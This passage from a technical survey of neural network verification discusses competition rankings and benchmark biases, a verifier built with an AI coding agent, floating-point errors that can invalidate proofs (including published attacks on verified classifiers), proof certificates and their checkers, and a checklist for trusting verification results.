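| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 254 |

A verifier can solve more instances than another and still score lower. In 2025, nnenum solved almost 500 more instances than NNV but ranked below it. Its lead in solved instances came from safeNLP, where it solved 976 and NNV solved 348. That benchmark contained 40% of all instances that year but was worth only a sixteenth of the possible score.

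Penalties can also change a tool's ranking. In 2026, wrong answers reduced NeuralSAT's scores on safeNLP and on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples to 0. Without the penalties, it would have scored about 140 more points and finished third, ahead of PyRAT. Technical progress does not fully explain its rise from last place in 2024 to second in 2025, because in 2024 it lost points for correct answers in an unexpected file format.

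The 2025 organisers conclude that "the best-performing tools seem to converge to GPU-enabled linear bound propagation methods", combined with branch and bound. The 2024 report contains the same sentence, and the 2026 report repeats the judgement. The top two tools in each of the last two years fit this description. PyRAT, which came second in 2024, fits it less well because it ran on a machine without a GPU and relies on zonotopes, which are sets written as a centre plus weighted error terms that different neurons can share.

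The agreement among the leading verifiers is also less independent than it looks, because NeuralSAT shares a bounding library with α,β-CROWN and its success is partly due to that library's quality.

### Vibecheck: second place after two months

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues quote their description of it as "vibe-coded", meaning the AI wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language. The tool combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes like those of α-CROWN with a branch-and-bound search on the GPU.

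Vibecheck had the top score, alone or tied, on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the organisers marked none of its answers wrong. It fell furthest behind the winner, α,β-CROWN, on traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. nnenum, an older tool from the same university, came eleventh, though it ran without a GPU.

The result shows that a small team with an AI coding agent can now rebuild most of the field's best methods quickly. It is weaker evidence that an AI can invent better ones. Most of vibecheck's components come from published work, although its developers suggest that the GPU search may be new. Bak also had years of experience with nnenum and the competition, which he helps to organise.

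### SuperSimple: how far a verifier gets without splitting

SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, never splits a problem. It first looks for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the violation. If the attack fails, SuperSimple tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and it returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. It ran without a GPU.

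This was enough to solve 1,551 instances, or 46% of the total, and to finish ninth of 13. Comparing its answers with those of α,β-CROWN shows where splitting helps:

| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 1,007 | 1,182 | 85% |
| Proofs | 544 | 1,982 | 27% |

An ordinary attack finds most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs need stronger methods. α,β-CROWN differs from the other tool mainly in its use of splitting, but it also had a GPU, cuts and tuned settings, so the gap in proofs is an upper estimate of what splitting adds.

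SuperSimple's results also show that some benchmarks have become too easy. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances on malbeware, a set of malware classifiers, so a high score there is not evidence of a good search. On cifar100 it proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties. This gap exists partly because the benchmark's designers had removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove.

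### Who chooses and who tunes

Developers can adapt their tools to each benchmark before the competition. NNV's team, for example, chooses a different sequence of methods depending on the benchmark. A competition score therefore measures how a tool performs when its own developers configure it. König instead used default settings to reproduce what a user would experience without expert help. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, so a user with a new network may see results closer to König's than to the competition's. Testing a few representative queries before choosing a tool is worthwhile.

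Participants also help choose the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the rest go into an extended track. Teams have some reason to vote for benchmarks that their tools can handle. They can also propose benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN's team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in the 2026 regular track.

This does not explain α,β-CROWN's lead. If we leave out those seven benchmarks, the order of the top four stays the same:

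| Tool | Score on the other 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,700 |
| vibecheck | 1,633 |
| PyRAT | 1,433 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,373 |

α,β-CROWN had the top score on every one of the 17. The check cannot remove a subtler bias, which is that the whole field may favour problems that suit bound propagation.

### Hardware and time limits

Comparing tools on machines of equal cost is reasonable, but it does not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the machine. In 2026, the top eight tools all ran on the GPU machine, and the three whose teams chose the CPU machine came ninth, eleventh and twelfth. The GPU tools' advantage could come from better bounds, the graphics card, or both. The ablation studies in the earlier sections are better evidence on that question because they change one component at a time.

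König points out that the usual comparison can also undervalue CPU tools. A GPU verifier typically uses the whole card for one query, whereas a machine with 64 cores can run 64 single-core queries at once. A user with thousands of queries may care more about the total time than the time for each query. The competition does not measure total time, although its organisers are considering a batch mode.

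Time limits also hide differences between tools. On the first ACAS Xu query of 2026, nnenum took 1 second, PyRAT 2 and NNV 98, and each earned 10 points. With a one-minute limit, NNV would have earned nothing. Limits vary between benchmarks, from 20 seconds per instance for safeNLP to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. A tool that needs an hour to prove a hard property scores the same as one that could never prove it, so the ranking is a poor guide to how tools perform when left running overnight.

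### Network size and difficulty

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the 2026 regular track, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances. Some of those instances change a single pixel, which probably leaves most neurons stable. A benchmark on the stability of a simulated quadrotor uses a network with only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80 of its instances, but no other tool solved more than nine.

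The number of unstable neurons would be more informative, but the competition reports don't include it. The ReluSplitter benchmark varies this number deliberately. It takes a network from an older benchmark and rewrites it so that some stable neurons become unstable, while the network still computes the same function. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 120 instances, while PyRAT solved 94 and Bright 82.

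When a paper reports a proof about a network with millions of parameters, a reader should check the size of the input region, how many neurons were unstable, and how the network was trained. It also helps to know how many instances a method without splitting can solve.

### Why a lower-ranked tool can still help

A ranking does not show whether two tools solve the same instances. If two tools each solve 100 of 150 instances, they may solve the same 100 or have only 50 in common. In the second case, together they solve all 150.

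König measures a tool's contribution to a group in two ways. The marginal contribution is the number of instances the group could not solve without the tool. The Shapley value is the average number of instances the tool adds, taken over every order in which the tools could join the group. Suppose A and B both solve the same 100 instances and C solves ten others. A and B have marginal contributions of 0, because each duplicates the other, while C has 10. The Shapley values are 50, 50 and 10, because A and B split the credit for the instances they share.

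König concludes that the best verifiers complement each other and that none is consistently ahead. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and another tool, PeregriNN, both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other could not. The small numbers of queries that all tools solved in König's own experiments also support this conclusion, but they overstate how much the tools complement each other. A single tool that cannot read a network's file format reduces the count for that network to zero.

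A second tool could add less in the 2026 competition, because α,β-CROWN left only 209 of the 3,373 regular instances (6%) unsolved. Other tools did solve some of those. On the tinyimagenet benchmark, for example, vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 38.

ACT, which finished tenth, may have solved the most instances that the winner, α,β-CROWN, did not. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. If ACT's answers are right, it solved at least 77 instances that α,β-CROWN did not. But the benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as wrong. Because scores are relative to the best tool, ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score on the vision transformer benchmark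 from 100 to 61.5.

A second verifier is most likely to help when the first one runs with default settings and leaves many queries unresolved. One that computes its bounds differently, as PyRAT does with zonotopes, is preferable because two tools built on the same library may fail on the same queries.

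## Checking that a reported proof or counterexample is right

A user can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample that comes with it. An UNSAT answer usually comes without a proof, so the user has to trust a large program that may have bugs or make rounding errors. A few verifiers also write a certificate for UNSAT answers, which a much simpler program can check.

### How rounding changes an answer

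The proofs in the earlier sections assume exact real numbers, but computers store a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the correct label's score minus a wrong label's score is

1 + 0.004 − 1 − 0.002.

The exact margin is 0.002, so the correct label wins. Working from left to right, the computer rounds 1.004 to 1.00, subtracts 1 to get 0, then subtracts 0.002 to get −0.002, so the wrong label wins. A proof that the margin is positive is therefore valid for the network in exact arithmetic but not for this software.

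Reversing every sign gives the opposite error. The exact margin is then −0.002, but the computer gets 0.002, so a genuine counterexample appears to fail when a user replays it. If the computer cancels the 1 and the −1 first, it gets the right answer in both cases.

Networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven digits. The rounding errors are therefore far smaller, but they build up over thousands of additions. The order of those additions is often unknown. The standard network format, ONNX, doesn't specify it, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Software may also merge layers, run operations in parallel or switch between convolution algorithms, so the same network file can give different outputs on different machines.

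The verifier also makes its own rounding errors. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would remove them, but the deployed network would still differ from the exact one.

### Safeguards in Reluplex and Planet

Reluplex may perform millions of pivots, and each one adds rounding error to the tableau. After every 5,000 pivots, Katz and colleagues used the original equations to recalculate the basic variables from the current values of the non-basic ones, then added up the differences from the basic variables' current values. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, they rebuilt the tableau from the original equations with a short series of pivots. Most of their experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

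Reluplex periodically checks its roundoff error and rebuilds its tableau if the error is too large, but the Reluplex paper states that this "does not guarantee soundness". The rebuilding also uses floating-point arithmetic, and the solver can make a wrong decision between two checks. The ReluVal group later found that some of the counterexamples Reluplex reported were false.

Planet uses double precision and a fixed safety margin of 0.0001 when it compares neuron values to derive clauses and phases. Ehlers added no other protection, arguing that the weights in his networks were not extreme. His results agreed with those of Yices, which uses exact arithmetic. This is good evidence that the margin was adequate for those networks, but whether it is adequate for others depends on the scale of their values. If a network's scores differ by only 10⁻⁷, the margin is 1,000 times larger than the differences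 between them.

### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these errors. They trained robust classifiers for digits and small colour photographs and attacked the proofs of MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier, in three steps:

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Darkening it by a further 10⁻⁷ or less made the proof fail.
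2. They used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to a wrong label.
3. They added random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that image, and kept those that lowered the margin.

They tested 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the convolution layers, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a misclassified image inside the region that MIPVerify had declared safe. The fastest implementation, which uses the Winograd algorithm and has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases the image from step 2 was already misclassified, so the attack needed no random changes.

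These images were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the 26% success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary proofs fail. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports misclassified images within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

Loose bounds give some accidental protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds need a larger margin. Jia and Rinard then defeated CROWN too by designing the network themselves. They built a neuron whose largest possible pre-activation is exactly 0, so it is never active in exact arithmetic, and set the competing score to 10⁻⁷. Rounding errors made the neuron active and changed the label in all five implementations. Accepting networks from an untrusted supplier is therefore riskier than verifying one's own.

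An obvious remedy is to prove robustness for a slightly larger region than necessary. This helps against small errors, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing, since the error may be larger than the added margin. They suggest three stronger options:

- **Exact arithmetic in the verifier.** It is slow, and the result applies only to software that also runs the network exactly.
- **Outward rounding**, as in ReluVal. The bounds then allow for rounding errors, but only those of the implementation they were designed for.
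- **Coarse, fixed steps for weights and outputs.** If the steps are larger than any possible rounding error, the software can round the error away.

Some current tools address the problem. In a description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT's developers say that its bounds remain sound under floating-point arithmetic. A user still has to check whether this claim covers the way the deployed software runs the network.

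### Certificates for UNSAT answers

Marabou can write a certificate for an UNSAT answer, using the method in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022). The certificate consists of weights for a set of linear constraints that make their weighted sum an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma implies that such weights exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

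The running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), needs only a small proof. Suppose the solver searches for a violation with f ≤ −0.1 and splits on neuron c. As before, the superscripts b and f mark a neuron's pre-activation and output. The extra variables s_a and s_c equal each neuron's output minus its pre-activation, so they are never negative and are 0 when the neuron is active.

| Equation | Weight if c is active | Weight if c is inactive |
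|---|---|---|
| f − aᶠ + cᶠ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| aᶠ − aᵇ − s_a = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aᵇ − x = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cᶠ − cᵇ − s_c = 0 | −1 | 0 |
| cᵇ − x = −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

If c is active, the weighted sum gives f − s_a + s_c = 0.5. But f is at most −0.1, s_a is at least 0 and s_c is 0, so the left side cannot exceed −0.1. If c is inactive, the sum gives f − aᶠ + cᶠ = 0. Here aᶠ is at least 0 and cᶠ is 0, so the left side again cannot exceed −0.1. Both cases are impossible, so the property holds.

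Any weights that produce a contradiction are a valid proof, even if the simplex run that found them was full of rounding errors.

Marabou obtains the weights by recording how it combined the original equations to form each tableau row. For every variable, it also stores one set of weights that explains the current lower bound and another that explains the upper bound. When it tightens a bound, it updates these weights instead of adding a new proof step.

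Some deductions depend on the ReLU itself, so no sum of linear equations can justify them. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its pre-activation is also at most 5. Marabou stores such a step as a lemma, with the name of the rule and the weights that prove the bound it started from.

The full certificate is a tree that copies the search. Each split becomes a branching point, and each finished subproblem becomes a leaf with its own weights. A separate checker then does the following:

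1. It confirms that the tree starts from the right network and property.
2. At each branching point, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of one ReLU.
3. It checks each lemma against a fixed list of rules.
4. At each leaf, it adds up the equations and confirms the contradiction.

The checker never searches, chooses a split or solves an LP, so it can be far simpler than the verifier.

### What certificates cost

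Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou reported 113 as UNSAT. The check failed on 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves. These were spread over 16 queries, so about one proof in seven had at least one faulty leaf. The SMT solver cvc5, which uses more reliable arithmetic, showed that all 77 leaves were UNSAT, in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers were right even though some of its proofs contained errors.

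Writing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. The true overhead is probably higher, because the group had to switch off the parts of Marabou's bound tightening that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou's preprocessing did run, but the certificates don't cover it.

Proof size is a bigger obstacle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports that proof-producing Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, even with 16 GB. The paper's method traces which lemmas each contradiction uses and deletes the rest, then deletes any used lemmas that the contradiction doesn't need. For example, if a sum comes to −2 where it should be 0, a looser bound that raises it to −1 still gives a contradiction, so the lemma that supplied the tighter bound can be deleted.

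The sizes and times below are averages over queries that every version solved. Size counts the sets of weights in a proof.

| Version | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Out of memory | Proof size | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 41 | 0 | 57 | 302,021 | 66.4 |
| Unused lemmas deleted | 107 | 44 | 29 | 0 | 59,231 | 8.7 |
| Dispensable lemmas deleted too | 104 | 44 | 21 | 11 | 52,890 | 7.8 |

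The simpler version solved the most queries, although its proofs were slightly larger. Deleting lemmas increased solving time on ACAS Xu by about 11% to 13%. On a digit classifier with seven layers of 250 neurons, checking an original proof took an average of 1,633 seconds, longer than solving a query took on average. The second step cut the average checking time to 266 seconds.

### Who checks the checker

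A checker is useful only if it is more trustworthy than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) requires the checker to be much simpler than the verifier and to give strong guarantees of its own. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, so it meets only part of this standard.

A stricter checker is written in Imandra, a programming language in which developers can also prove theorems about their code. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) began this work, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on. The checker is slower because it uses exact arithmetic. A user could run the fast checker on every proof and use the exact one only for the most important results.

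### Certificates for GPU verifiers

No leading GPU verifier appears to offer an equivalent to this. In their comparison of tools, Cordeiro and colleagues credit Marabou, but not α,β-CROWN, with proof certificates, and the 2026 description of α,β-CROWN that Ladner and colleagues reproduce doesn't mention any.

Any allowed α and β give a valid bound, so a verifier could save the values it used for each finished subproblem. A checker could then repeat one backward pass with exact or outward-rounded arithmetic, without tuning anything. The checker would also have to check the bounds l and u of every unstable neuron. Storing the saved values would be a problem too, because β-CROWN can process more than 100,000 subproblems a minute.

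Two recent projects supply parts of such a system. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a solver that exports the weights behind each bound and each contradiction. A checker would verify them using exact fractions. This would take time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

*TorchLean* (2026) works in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It computes interval and CROWN-style bounds on the same representation of the network that it runs, which removes one possible mismatch between the network verified and the network run. Its checker tests the network's structure, the bounds at each step, the phases and the final property. Even with these advances, a user who receives an UNSAT answer from α,β-CROWN today must still trust its code and arithmetic.

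### Tests with known answers

Developers can also test a verifier on queries whose answers they already know. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which the competition used in 2025 and 2026, consists of networks built from logic formulas, much like those in the NP-completeness proof. A SAT solver can settle each formula independently, so the benchmark can expose both false proofs and missed counterexamples. But the known answer may be wrong for the network if the formula was translated incorrectly, a risk illustrated by the faulty gadget in the 2017 hardness proof. Networks built from formulas also have regular weights, so tests on them reveal little about rounding errors in trained networks.

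*SoundnessBench* (2024) instead uses networks trained to misclassify inputs chosen in advance while classifying nearly everything around them correctly. Ordinary attacks fail to find these planted counterexamples, so a verifier has to start its proof search, where a bug could lead to a false proof. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

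An UNSAT answer to a query with a planted counterexample is wrong. A timeout doesn't count as an error, so a verifier that timed out on every query would pass this test. Passing is therefore weak evidence of soundness unless the verifier also proves many properties of similar networks.

### How the competition checks answers

The competition checks counterexamples but not proofs. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample; otherwise the organisers accept the other tool's UNSAT answer. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 wrong or unsupported answers from SobolBox, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA. SobolBox only samples inputs, so its count is unsurprising. These counts are minimums, because a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

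The organisers ignore the output a tool reports with its counterexample and recompute it from the input. Before 2026, they also allowed a small violation of the property's constraints, which could make a true property count as false. Under the stricter 2026 rule, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime computes the output on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but other tools lose no points for answering UNSAT.

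In the running example, suppose a violation requires f(x) ≥ 0.50005. The largest possible output is 0.5, so the right answer is UNSAT. But the input x = 0.7 gives 0.5, which is only 0.00005 below the threshold, so a tool that reports it as a counterexample earns the same 10 points as a tool that proves the property. This is a reasonable compromise for scoring, but a user who needs to know whether the property holds should not accept such a counterexample.

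### A checklist for accepting a result

1. **Check the query.** Confirm that the file describes a violation, not the desired property, and that the input ranges use the same scaling as the network. Then run a property that is known to be false and make sure the answer is SAT.
2. **For SAT, replay the input.** Check that it lies inside the region with no tolerance, then run it on the software and hardware that will be deployed. If the violation disappears there, treat the query as undecided.
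3. **For UNSAT, try to refute it.** Run a strong attack on the deployed network, starting from many points. One valid counterexample overrules any proof.
4. **Ask for a larger margin.** Repeat the proof with a stricter property or a slightly larger region. If it now fails, rounding errors could matter.
5. **Check the certificate, if there is one.** Use a separate program, preferably one with exact arithmetic, and send any leaf that fails to an exact solver.
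6. **If there is no certificate, use a second verifier.** Choose one that doesn't share the first tool's bounding library, and prefer one that accounts for rounding.
7. **Test the verifier on known answers.** Use networks of the same type and size, and the same settings as in the real run.
8. **Record what the result covers.** Keep the network file, the query, the tool's version and settings, and the details of the deployed software. Repeat the checks if the weights, the number format or the hardware changes.
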